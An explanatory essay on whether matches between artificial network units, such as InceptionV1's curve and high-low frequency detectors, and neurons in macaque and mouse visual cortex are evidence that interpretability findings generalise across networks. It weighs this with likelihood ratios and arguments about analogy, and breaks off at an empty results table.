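# Whether similarities between artificial and biological neurons show that interpretability findings generalise

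## Why would a neuron in a brain tell us anything about an artificial network?

Interpretability research tries to work out which properties of the input a trained neural network represents and how the network gets from there to an answer. Researchers who study image-recognition networks have several times found an artificial neuron that responds to much the same thing as cells in an animal's visual cortex. Such a match may suggest that the finding generalises. If evolution and training on photographs both produce neurons that respond to curves, then perhaps other networks trained on photographs will have them too. The strength of this inference depends on some details of both kinds of neuron.

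An artificial neuron, or unit, is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In many image networks that function turns negative sums into zero, so the unit's output is

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Units are arranged in layers. Each layer takes its inputs from the one before, and the last layer gives the answer, such as "clock" or "beagle". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve. The network represents some features with a single unit and others with a direction, which is a weighted combination of several units in a layer.

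Two more terms from neuroscience apply to both units and cells. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the input that can change its response, so for a visual neuron it is a patch of the scene. Selectivity is how much more strongly the neuron responds to some inputs than to others.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company OpenAI, takes most of its examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with the names of objects and animals. None of the labels is for curves, yet an early layer, mixed3b, contains a family of units that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each tuned to a different orientation. Many researchers doubted at the time that units have such tidy meanings, and *Zoom In* gives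 seven arguments that these ones do.

The researchers first used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to make one unit respond as strongly as possible. For these units the result is reliably a curve, and since the procedure adds only what raises the response, the curve must be what causes it. Second, they examined real photographs from ImageNet. Those that excite a unit most contain curves in the expected orientation, while those that excite it moderately tend to contain poorer or misaligned curves. Third, they drew their own curves, varying the orientation, curvature and background. The units respond only near their preferred orientation, and never strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. Fourth, they rotated the photographs that excite one unit. As the photographs turn, that unit's response fades and the unit for the next orientation responds instead,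 and this continues through the full circle.

The other three arguments rest on the weights. First, one can read a procedure for detecting curves from them. A curve unit in mixed3b gets most of its input from simpler curve and line units in earlier layers. The connection from an early curve unit to a later one of the same orientation is a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights in this grid lie along a curve, so the later unit adds up small tangent curves at each point of a larger one. Early units for the opposite orientation inhibit it along the same line. Second, the units that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which is where one would expect information about curves to be used. Third, the researchers set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the procedure, and got units that behave much like the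 trained ones.

This is a strong case, although Olah and colleagues concede that some other stimulus might also excite the units, provided that it is rare or its effect weak, and that they do not understand the role of many small weights. The claim that the units cover the full circle of orientations needed correcting. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions out of a large set, and found curve features at orientations where no single unit responds. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, went further by grouping directions into blocks. They found that a single block stays active for curves of every orientation and represents the orientation as a position on a continuous loop. On this account, the separate units each capture part of one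 feature. Nobody in this line of work doubts that the layer represents curves, but these results change what counts as the feature, and therefore what one ought to compare with a brain.

### Curve-selective neurons in the macaque

In a monkey's cortex, visual signals pass through areas V1, V2 and V4, and then the inferotemporal cortex. V1 cells respond to short edges at a particular orientation, while inferotemporal cells respond to complex objects. V4 is an intermediate stage, a little like the layer mixed3b in an artificial network, which lies between the pixel input and the neurons that detect dog heads.

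The classic V4 recordings relevant here are by the neuroscientists Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor. According to *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation*, they recorded the responses of 109 neurons to 366 different shapes. Every neuron responded to a variety of very different shapes, and none had a preferred overall shape. For most neurons, the shapes that produced a response shared a piece of boundary at one position. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* gives the example of a cell that responded to objects with a sharp convex curve at the top right.

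*Zoom In* also cites a preprint from a group at Peking University, which later published a fuller study. In that study Jiang, Andolina and colleagues (2021), in *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4*, made V4 neurons in two awake macaques produce a protein that glows when the cell is active, and watched 535 of them through a microscope while the animals looked at bars, corners and curves. They scored each neuron with an index that amounts to

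(C − O) / (C + O),

where C is the neuron's strongest response to any curve and O its strongest response to anything else. A value of 0.2 means that the best curve drives the cell one and a half times as hard as the best alternative. Of the 535 neurons 105 scored above 0.2, and 74 of those preferred curves by a statistically significant margin.

Curves and corners both contain several orientations, so a cell that responds to curves might respond to any mixture of orientations. To test this, the group used segments of hexagons, which look much like curves but consist of short straight pieces. Neurons that were very selective for smooth curves responded only weakly to these segments. Olah and colleagues ran the same sort of check with straight lines and corners and got the same result.

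Jiang and colleagues chose where to point the microscope after a coarser scan showed patches that prefer curves or corners, so 74 in 535 is not an estimate for V4 as a whole. It seems secure that such patches exist, because two other groups found them independently. Hu, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey*, measured changes in the light that the cortex reflects, in three hemispheres of two anaesthetised animals. The curved stripes they showed the animals were finer towards the edges of the image, so a preference for fine detail could in principle have produced the same map. But the curve patches overlapped little with the patches that prefer fine detail (13.9 per cent), and scrambled versions of the stripes, tested in one hemisphere, produced no structured map. Tang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, also found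 patches of neurons that prefer curved contours, though neighbouring cells varied a good deal in their shape tuning.

So the match is only a loose one. The neurons Pasupathy and Connor studied respond to a curve at a particular place on an object, whereas InceptionV1 applies the same curve-detecting weights at every position in the image. Fel and colleagues liken the curve code in mixed3b to that of V1 and V2, and they expect the V4 kind, which combines curvature with position on the object, only in deeper layers. It is therefore unclear which brain area holds the counterpart of even the best-studied units in InceptionV1. The match is also limited to responses. The V4 studies offer no equivalent of the three arguments from weights, and Jiang and colleagues could only guess at how their neurons become selective.

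The two kinds of neuron have little in common physically, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* explains. A biological neuron is a living cell that fires in sharp bursts of electricity and mostly passes signals on by releasing chemicals, which excite or inhibit the next cell. The pattern, strength and frequency of its signals can all carry information, whereas an artificial neuron, or unit, outputs one number. Biological neurons also come in many types, while the units in a layer all follow the same formula. Slower chemicals called neuromodulators spread across brain regions and change their behaviour over seconds to minutes, and InceptionV1 has no equivalent. Brain networks interact in feedback loops and their connections keep changing, while InceptionV1 processes an image in a single pass, with weights that stay fixed after training. It takes an artificial network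 of five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron.

These differences make it unsafe to assume that a network works like a brain just because both have "neurons". They also make any similarities more interesting, since these must have some other common cause, perhaps the way the visual world looks or the usefulness of curves for telling objects apart. However, some of the similarity is by design, because convolutional networks such as InceptionV1 are built around a simplified version of the model that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel developed from the visual cortex of cats, as Quanta Magazine notes.

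### From one network to the next

*Zoom In* makes three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, such as the one that builds curve detectors out of simpler units, and that people can study these just as rigorously. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The format comes from Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells. Schwann's third claim was badly wrong, and *Zoom In* argues that a strong claim is worth stating even at the risk of a similar error.

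"Zoom In" presents little evidence for universality and calls it "anecdotal". Curve detectors and another kind of early unit, high-low frequency detectors, appeared in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). A couple of low-level features also recurred in models trained on a different set of images, Places365. According to the paper, a proper test would characterise several features and show that the same features, with matching weights between them, form in many models. Correlated responses are not enough to show that two features are the same, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will often respond to the same photographs.

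Olah and colleagues discussed brains only after this, and at first as an afterthought. If the same features form in many artificial networks, they wrote, it is tempting to speculate that they form in biological ones too, and the overlap on curves was encouraging. They then reasoned in the other direction. If researchers found a feature in artificial networks and predicted it in biology, and neuroscientists then found it there, that would be "extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis". Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. On this reasoning, a discovery in an animal supports a claim about networks in general. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared the features that recur across networks to the similar anatomies of different animals, and said that some of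 the low-level ones "mirror results from neuroscience".

A brain counterpart might support any of three conclusions, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the feature is real in the network under study. For curve detectors, the match adds almost nothing to the case for this conclusion, because the seven arguments address it directly. A match might help more with a less closely studied unit, if we suspect that the researcher has read a human category into it. Even then, another experiment on the network is usually better, since researchers can record every unit's response to as many stimuli as they like. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists this first among interpretability's advantages over neuroscience.

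Another possible conclusion is that the same methods of analysis will work on both kinds of network. Barrett, Morcos and Macke point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that both fields have to make sense of representations that nobody designed. *Zoom In* borrowed several of its arguments from visual neuroscience, and thanks the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for stressing the importance of families of neurons. According to an attendee's blog post, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah told a large neuroscience conference this year that brains and language models both have neurons, and that neuroscientists could help to understand the models. The attendee agreed that some tools apply to both but thought the two differ fundamentally. In any case, a shared feature is weak evidence that a method will work on both systems, since the method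 could fail on both. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that there is little empirical evidence that neuroscience's usual tools find what they are meant to find, and wants researchers to test them on artificial networks first.

The most important conclusion is that the feature will appear in other networks. Interpretability is slow work. Olah and colleagues speak of thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and in the 2021 interview Olah said the largest circuit they had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions. If features recur, researchers can reuse what they learn from one model when studying the next, and could in time draw up what *Zoom In* calls a "periodic table of visual features". If features mostly do not recur, Olah and colleagues saw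 little choice but to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that they stop changing every year. They also thought that some lessons might transfer while others had to be learned from scratch. In that case, researchers would want to predict whether a newly described feature will recur, and a counterpart in a brain is one of the few clues available before anyone has examined another network.

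## How much can a match with a brain prove in principle?

A brain counterpart can be a good clue or a nearly worthless one, depending on how easily a match could have turned up anyway. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is universality, that the same features form in different networks, so

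likelihood ratio = P(match, if universality is true) / P(match, if universality is false).

The odds of universality after seeing the match are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a researcher has described 100 features of an image network and searches the neuroscience literature for anything similar. Each feature has a 2 per cent chance of an accidental look-alike, a brain cell that seems to respond to the same thing for no interesting reason. The probability that at least one of the 100 features has one is

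1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

If universality is true, the probability of at least one match can't be more than 1, so the ratio is at most 1/0.87, or about 1.15. A reader who gave universality even odds should now give it 54 per cent at most. Suppose the researcher had instead named a single feature before anyone looked, and that this feature has a 60 per cent chance of a match if universality is true (not 100, because neuroscientists might record from the wrong area). The ratio is then 0.6/0.02 = 30, and a match would take a reader from even odds to 97 per cent. The starting point still matters, since a reader who began at 1 per cent would only get to 23 per cent.

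Comparing 100 features is sound if the researcher reports how many matched. By chance alone, about two would match, and ten or more would match less than once in ten thousand attempts. If universality gave each feature a 60 per cent chance of matching, about sixty would match. So a single match out of 100 is strong evidence against this form of universality, although a paper that mentioned only the match would seem to support it.

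Nobody knows the true rate of accidental look-alikes, and two things can change it a lot. The first is that features come in families. If the 100 features belong to ten families whose members match or fail together, there are effectively only ten comparisons, so the probability of an accidental match falls to 18 per cent and the ratio can be as high as 5.5. The second is the number of brain cells searched. If a laboratory records 500 cells, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of resembling the chosen feature by accident, it will find a look-alike 39 per cent of the time. Even a feature named in advance then gives a ratio of 2.5 at best. A vague description of the feature also makes an accidental match more likely, because more cells will fit it.

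### Prediction and hindsight

Naming the feature before making the comparison is valuable because it fixes what counts as a match and how many comparisons there are. The timing does not itself strengthen the evidence. A researcher who only ever had one candidate and ran one test would be equally justified in reporting the match afterwards, but readers would have to trust that there were no other candidates or tests.

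Olah and colleagues describe curve detectors, one of the two features they discuss most, as the kind of feature one might guess in advance. Neuroscientists had already reported curve-selective cells in V4. High-low frequency detectors, the other feature, respond to coarse patterns on one side of their receptive field and fine patterns on the other, which seems to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues did not anticipate these detectors and were at first confused by them. Nobody is likely to have read that category into the network out of habit, so a brain counterpart would be harder to dismiss.

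*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) takes a standard for good predictions from the philosopher Ronald Giere. His example is the X-ray photograph that supported Watson and Crick's model of DNA. Enough was known about X-ray patterns to say that this one was very likely if the model was right and unlikely if the molecule had a different structure. The likelihood ratio divides the first probability by the second, and people who are impressed by a match tend to consider only the first.

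Cao and Yamins think that predicting the responses of visual neurons passes Giere's test. Networks trained only to sort photographs into categories, without any brain recordings, predicted activity in V1, V4 and inferotemporal cortex. Several controls did worse, including untrained networks, shallower networks, layers that correspond to a different brain area, and even neurons from other areas. This is good evidence that the prediction problem isn't trivial. But the evidence concerns how well whole layers fit, and a layer can predict a brain area well even if no single unit in it has a counterpart there.

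According to the blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that the evidence for networks recognising objects as humans do is remarkably weak on closer inspection. They recommend severe testing, in which a result supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false.

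Failed predictions have to count as well. In the invented example, a named feature with no brain counterpart has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.98, or about 0.41, which lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 29 per cent. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, observe that researchers rarely count failures this way. When a network's activity correlates with brain data, they conclude that it works like a brain. When the same network labels a panda as a gibbon after an imperceptible change to the pixels, they conclude that it needs better training. Favourable results shouldn't raise one's confidence if no result would lower it.

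### What a brain and a network have in common

Even if universality is false, a brain and a network could match by accident or because something shaped both of them. That shared influence may or may not shape the next network.

The Gabor filter is the best-understood example. It is a patch of stripes that fades out towards the edges:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2) · cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ)).

Here x and y are positions in the image, f sets how fine the stripes are, and θ sets their orientation. The first factor produces the fading, and the second produces the stripes. A neuron with weights in this pattern responds to edges of one orientation at one place. The formula describes many V1 cells fairly well, and Olah and colleagues say it is widely accepted that the first layer of a vision model trained on natural images will learn such filters.

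In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained similar patterns from a much simpler system. As Cao and Yamins recount, they optimised a single layer to transmit images with as little activity as possible. Roughly, the layer has to minimise

(error in the transmitted image) + λ × (total activity),

where λ is the price of activity. Natural images contain many smooth regions with edges between them, so a layer with edge-like filters can describe an image with only a few active units. Nobody built the filters in, and the layer had no objects to recognise.

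So V1 and the first layer of an image network may resemble each other because of the statistics of natural images, together with some pressure towards efficiency. If so, the next network trained on photographs will very probably have edge filters too. The match with V1 would then be a good basis for predicting the features of networks trained on photographs, but not those of a network trained on protein sequences.

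Image statistics don't explain everything about V1. Cao and Yamins report that an early layer of a deep network trained to categorise objects predicts V1 responses substantially better than either the Gabor formula or the sparse-coding model. They infer that V1 is the way it is partly because later areas must recognise objects from its output. A shared task gives some reason to expect findings to generalise to other networks that do that task. There is less reason to expect them to generalise to a network that estimates distances from the same photographs, especially to its later layers, which are closer to the output.

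A third common cause is that people made the training data. They photographed what interested them and chose the labels. InceptionV1 has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, and Olah and colleagues connect this with its large number of units for dogs. If a network has a unit for something that people care about, and a human brain has cells for it too, the brain is hardly independent evidence, because people with similar brains selected the data. This may not matter much in practice. Most networks that interpretability researchers want to understand also learn from human photographs and writing, and the feature could well recur in all of them, though it might not recur in a robot that learned from its own camera.

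Similar design can also produce a match, since convolutional networks borrow from the visual cortex. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) note in *Should attention be all we need?* that transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image models, had no biological inspiration. A feature that cortex shares with a convolutional network may therefore come partly from the borrowed design, and might not appear in a transformer.

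A more awkward possibility is that the method of analysis produces the match. Suppose a researcher shows every neuron a bar, a corner and a curve, and names it after whichever drives it hardest. If the responses were pure noise, about a third of the neurons would still be labelled curve neurons, in both the brain and the network. The finding would recur in every other network because the procedure guarantees it, so this apparent universality would not be evidence of how any of the networks work. This is a good reason to follow Lindsay's recommendation and test the tools on systems where researchers can check the answer.

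### When is an argument from analogy justified?

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse divided the comparison between a model and its target into three parts, using the example of a gas modelled as billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, such as the fact that balls and molecules both move and collide. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the fact that billiard balls have colours and molecules don't. The neutral analogy consists of the properties that nobody yet knows whether the two share, and these are the source of new predictions.

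For curve units and V4 cells, the positive analogy includes a preference for smooth curves over straight lines. The negative analogy includes nearly everything about how the two kinds of neuron work physically. The neutral analogy includes detecting a curve by adding up small tangent curves, which the units in InceptionV1 do but V4 cells may or may not do. Hesse thought that the known similarities must be causally connected with the property one wants to infer, and that the known differences must not affect the causes that matter, so counting similarities is not enough. The common causes above are therefore important, because we can't predict which other networks will respond to curves without some idea of why V4 and InceptionV1 both do.

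Guest and Martin make a related point with an example from the philosopher John Norton. We can infer the melting point of a chemical element from one sample, but we can't infer the melting point of all wax from one piece, because "wax" covers various mixtures. The two inferences have the same logical form, and only facts about elements and waxes make one good and the other bad. It is an open question whether "image network" is more like the name of an element or more like "wax".

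Guest and Martin mainly criticise a fallacy called affirming the consequent. The fallacious argument is "If a model does what people do, it will correlate with brain data; this model correlates with brain data; therefore it does what people do." The conclusion doesn't follow, because quite different mechanisms can give the same results. A clockwork clock and a digital clock may look identical from outside, but it would be a mistake to infer that the digital one needs winding because the clockwork one does. Guest and Martin are writing about inferences from networks to brains, but the inference from a brain match to other networks is invalid for the same reason.

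One reply is that scientists are not trying to prove anything by deduction. The blog post *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* illustrates the fallacy with a Socrates who is always in a foul mood when he rises early. His foul mood doesn't prove that he rose early, since he may have other reasons for it, but most real situations call for learning from experience rather than deduction. If he is cheerful on most days when he doesn't rise early, a foul mood is quite good evidence that he did. Guest and Martin accept that inference to the best explanation has the same form as the fallacy. They reply that it needs good explanations to choose from, which the field may not have yet, and that using probabilities can't make up for a premise that the facts don't support. This seems right, and their objection concerns the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability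 of a match if universality is false. If many kinds of network could produce the same match, then the match is probable whether or not universality is true.

Philosophers of physics have had a similar dispute about black holes. Theory predicts that black holes give off a faint glow, called Hawking radiation, which nobody can measure from Earth. Physicists have built laboratory systems that imitate a black hole's horizon, such as fluids from which sound cannot escape, and looked for equivalent radiation in them. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argued in 2017 that such experiments can support the claim about real black holes. With Hartmann, they modelled this support using probabilities in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), and found that it levels off, so even a very large and varied set of laboratory systems would not settle the matter.

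Suppose, again with invented numbers, that black holes radiate with probability 0.8 if they share a certain mechanism with the fluids, and 0.1 if they don't. Experiments on more fluids can make the shared mechanism almost certain, but they can't raise confidence in the radiation above 0.8. Similarly, finding curve cells in more species can't raise confidence about the next artificial network above the ceiling set by the link between brains and that network.

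Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich reject even this modest conclusion in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018). In their view, an experiment on an analogue system can only confirm claims about that system. Extending the result from a fluid to a black hole requires assuming that the same description fits both, and measurements on the fluid don't test that assumption. The objection has some force when the target can't be examined directly, but much less in interpretability, where anyone who doubts that a finding carries over to another network can examine that network.

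### Do hard tasks leave only a few solutions?

Cao and Yamins give a general reason to expect matches, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, so the more alike any two successful systems are likely to be. They call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Many different networks can distinguish two simple shapes on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories. If primates and image classifiers can both do something that difficult, they may do it in similar ways because few ways are possible.

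Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology: if every solution to A also solves B, then A can't have more solutions than B. This doesn't show that the solutions to A resemble each other, because a small set can still contain the two most different members of a larger one. One has to look at the solutions to find out whether they are similar.

They also admit that evolution worked under constraints that networks don't have, such as limited energy and a limited set of proteins. A brain structure may be common among animals only because they all inherited it, even though other structures would have worked equally well. An artificial network inherited nothing, so if it develops the same structure, inheritance becomes a less likely explanation, unless its designers copied the relevant part from the brain.

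Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since turned part of the idea into mathematics. They consider two networks, A and B, with similar layers. Two layers are weakly aligned if the activity of one is a weighted combination of the activity of the other plus a constant,

z_B = T z_A + a,

where z_A and z_B list the sums that the units compute before applying their simple function, and T loses no information. They are strongly aligned if each unit in A has its own partner in B, with the same response up to a scaling factor. Strong alignment sounds like a much more demanding condition, but their first theorem shows that it can follow from the weak one. If two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then every unit in the earlier layer that the task really uses has a partner.

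The proof relies on the function max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. When a unit's sum crosses zero on some inputs, and later units use its output, the kink appears in the next layer. A weighted combination can stretch or shift a kink but can't remove it. So if the units of the two networks were not lined up before the kink, their activities would no longer fit each other after it. In a smooth version of the function, the curvature has the same effect.

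The share of units in A's layer that are sure to have partners is at least

m / d,

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can do the task. With invented numbers, a task that needs 100 units guarantees partners for 80 per cent of a layer of 125. In a layer of 1,000 units it guarantees them for only 10 per cent. A second set of theorems shows that for two minimal solutions to a hard enough task, weak alignment at the last layer is enough to force alignment at all the earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is "probably inevitable".

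That conclusion goes further than the theorems justify. Real networks are almost never exactly aligned, which Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge by also proving approximate versions. A more serious problem is that the theorems concern networks with few or no spare units, whereas networks in practical use tend to have many. Brains also fall outside the class of systems the theorems describe. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that the branches of a biological neuron transform its inputs before the cell adds them up, which artificial units do not do. The theorems do make it more plausible that two artificial networks with few spare units and the same demanding task will share units. For a match with a brain, they are encouraging but do not provide a value for the likelihood ratio.

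### Why not just compare artificial networks with each other?

Researchers can test whether a feature recurs in artificial networks by examining more of them. Olah's 2021 essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* wasn't about this question, but the reasons it gives for why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's are also strong reasons to take this approach.

Besides unlimited recordings, interpretability researchers have all the weights. Neuroscientists who mapped every connection in a brain would still not know how strong each one was, or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Convolutional networks also have far fewer distinct neurons to study, because they reuse their weights across the image. Olah estimates that early vision in InceptionV1 has about 1,000 units, even on a generous definition, compared with some 150 million neurons in human V1. Researchers can delete a unit or rewrite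 part of a circuit and see what changes, and Olah adds that this research causes no animal suffering. They can also all study the same network. Olah's colleagues know unit 447 in layer mixed4c as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron can't record from it, and the laboratory that found it will soon be unable to as well.

Another advantage is feature visualisation, which establishes causes. Neuroscientists have developed a similar method, in which they train an artificial network to predict a biological neuron's responses and then synthesise images that excite the artificial neuron. Olah finds it unclear whether this also establishes causes, because the images may contain things that excite the artificial neuron but don't affect the biological one.

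Each match between two artificial networks is therefore better evidence than a match with a brain. Researchers can compare weights and the effects of deletion as well as responses, so they will mistake fewer accidental similarities for real matches. They can also collect many more cases. Suppose they pick twenty networks at random from the kind they care about and find the feature in all twenty. If only 86 per cent of such networks formed it, this would happen about one time in twenty, so the true share is probably higher. A single match with a brain could not support so definite a conclusion. The objection seems correct to me for networks similar to those that already exist.

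The calculation assumes that the twenty networks are independent, however, and they rarely are. They may share a training set, a learning algorithm and much of their design. Survey statisticians have a formula for this: n cases with an average correlation of ρ are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, an invented figure, then twenty networks are worth 1.9 independent cases, and a thousand are still worth slightly less than two. The four classifiers in which Olah and colleagues found curve detectors were all convolutional networks.

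A brain is much less similar to an artificial network than another artificial network is. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite six minimum requirements that the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly set out in 1998 for a biologically inspired network, including signals that travel in both directions and learning that uses only local information. Networks of the time met two of them, and the field had made little further progress by 2022 because researchers were pursuing performance rather than realism. Although these differences make networks less useful as models of the brain, they strengthen the evidence from a match, because a feature that appears in both systems despite so many differences probably doesn't depend on the details of either.

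The distance between brains and artificial networks also makes finding a match stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose that a feature which recurs across artificial networks has only a 10 per cent chance of having a recognisable brain counterpart, and that a feature which doesn't recur still has a 2 per cent chance of having one by accident. Finding a counterpart then multiplies by 5 the odds that the feature recurs. Failing to find one multiplies them by 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92, so it is little reason to give up on the feature.

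Finding the same match in the brains of related species doesn't add much evidence. Macaques and humans inherited their visual cortex from a common ancestor, so finding curve cells in both is closer to one observation than to two. Finding them in an insect or an octopus would be more informative.

The comparison with a brain is therefore most useful for networks that nobody can examine yet. In 2020 a researcher could have looked for curve detectors in many convolutional classifiers. By 2022, according to Fishman and Hancox-Li, the five best models on the main image-classification benchmark were transformers. No survey of convolutional networks, however large, could have shown which features would also appear in transformers. The visual cortex was at least a system that worked differently from convolutional networks and that researchers could already study.

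## Did artificial networks predict a cell type later found in mice?

High-low frequency detectors have come closest to meeting the test that Olah and colleagues proposed, in which researchers find a feature in artificial networks and neuroscientists then find it in an animal. Interpretability researchers described the detectors in detail in January 2021, and in February 2026 neuroscientists reported that many neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond most strongly to similar patterns. The neuroscientists were not testing a prediction, although the findings came in the right order for a successful one. The mouse neurons also differ from the artificial units in ways that affect how strong the match is as evidence.

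### Fifteen units in InceptionV1

Spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is, so narrow stripes have a higher spatial frequency than broad ones. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) reports fifteen units in InceptionV1 that respond to a fine pattern on one side of their receptive field and a coarse one on the other. The units are in mixed3a, the layer just before the one with the curve detectors.

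The evidence is similar to that for curves. Schubert and colleagues first used feature visualisation to synthesise a batch of images that all had to excite a unit strongly but differ from one another. Anything the images had in common was therefore probably something the unit needed. All of them had fine detail on one side only.

Schubert and colleagues next looked at the ImageNet photographs that most excite the units. Many show a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head or the lattice of a microphone. But a unit can also respond to the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, or to the lettering of a watermark. They conclude that the units often respond at object boundaries but are not the same as boundary detectors. Finally, they drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, and varied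 the angle of the dividing line and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded only to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

There were at least two ways in which the network could have built such a unit. It could have combined earlier units that already respond to a change of frequency in a particular direction. Or it could have combined units that respond to fine or coarse patterns at any angle, and placed them on opposite sides. To find out which, Schubert and colleagues approximated the weights into each detector as

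w(c, p) ≈ h(c) · s_H(p) + l(c) · s_L(p).

Here w(c, p) is the weight from earlier unit c at position p in the receptive field. The non-negative numbers h(c) and l(c) measure how strongly unit c belongs to each of two groups. The maps s_H and s_L show where each group excites or inhibits the detector.

The researchers found the same two groups for every detector. When they showed the groups plain patterns, one responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of the pattern's angle. The two maps are nearly mirror images, so where the high-frequency group excites the detector, the low-frequency group inhibits it. The detectors therefore differ only in how the two groups are arranged. One earlier unit already responds to contrasts of texture, but its weights suggest that the detectors use it just as another source of information about high frequencies.

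This analysis has two weaknesses. It leaves out the function that turns negative sums into zero, so it only approximates how one layer affects another. InceptionV1 also passes information between the two layers through a small number of units, and this bottleneck could itself produce a tidy division into groups. Schubert and colleagues found similar groups in networks without the bottleneck, which largely answers the second concern.

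In the next layer, the detectors mainly contribute to units that respond to object boundaries. Eight of the twenty units in that layer with the strongest connections to the detectors help to detect boundaries of some kind. These eight units usually respond in the same way whichever side has the finer pattern. They also combine frequency with other clues, such as edges and changes of colour.

Individual units of the same kind appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through each network's layers, compared with about 33 per cent in InceptionV1. The similar depth is interesting because the networks, though all convolutional, differ a good deal in design. In each network, the detectors cover the full circle of directions. The evidence about training data is weaker. Schubert and colleagues found a few candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs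 of places. They expected most practical datasets to produce the detectors, but could imagine an artificial one that wouldn't.

### Building a digital twin of a mouse's neurons

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied how an image can change without weakening a neuron's response. Neuroscientists call this tolerance "invariance". The classic example is the complex cell in primary visual cortex (V1), which responds to stripes of one orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall, whereas a simple cell responds only when the bands are in particular places. Researchers had mostly looked for invariance with stimuli they chose in advance, such as stripes or faces, so they might have missed other kinds.

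Ding and colleagues used a model to generate the stimuli instead. On the first day, they showed an awake mouse 5,100 grey photographs from ImageNet for half a second each. Meanwhile, they recorded thousands of V1 neurons through a microscope using calcium imaging, which relies on a glowing protein and was also used in Jiang and colleagues' study of macaques. Overnight, they trained four convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any photograph, correcting for the mouse's eye movements, pupil size and running. The average of the four networks' predictions served as a digital twin of the recorded neurons.

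To measure the twin's accuracy, the researchers correlated its predictions for each neuron with the recorded responses to 100 photographs that were not in its training data, then divided this correlation by the highest value that the noise in the neuron's responses would allow. The median across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice was 0.71. That is comparable to the best models of mouse V1, but it leaves a fair amount of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

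For each neuron, the group synthesised the image that the twin predicted would excite it most, which I will call the best image. They then synthesised twenty "varied exciting inputs" by minimising

average of max(0.85 − rᵢ / r_best, 0) − λ · (distance between the two most similar images),

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image i and r_best is the predicted response to the best image. The first part penalises any image that falls below 85 per cent of the best response. The second rewards variety, and λ sets how much variety counts. As with the batches of images that Schubert and colleagues made, whatever survives in all twenty images is probably essential to the neuron.

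For many neurons, the twenty images shared a structure. One part of the receptive field contained a fixed pattern, while the other contained what looked like pieces cut from different places in a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They tested the description by building new images with the best image's pattern in the fixed part and a random piece of a synthesised texture in the variable part.

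On the second day they found the same neurons again under the microscope and recorded from them while showing the mice the images.

| Images shown to the mice | Average response | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
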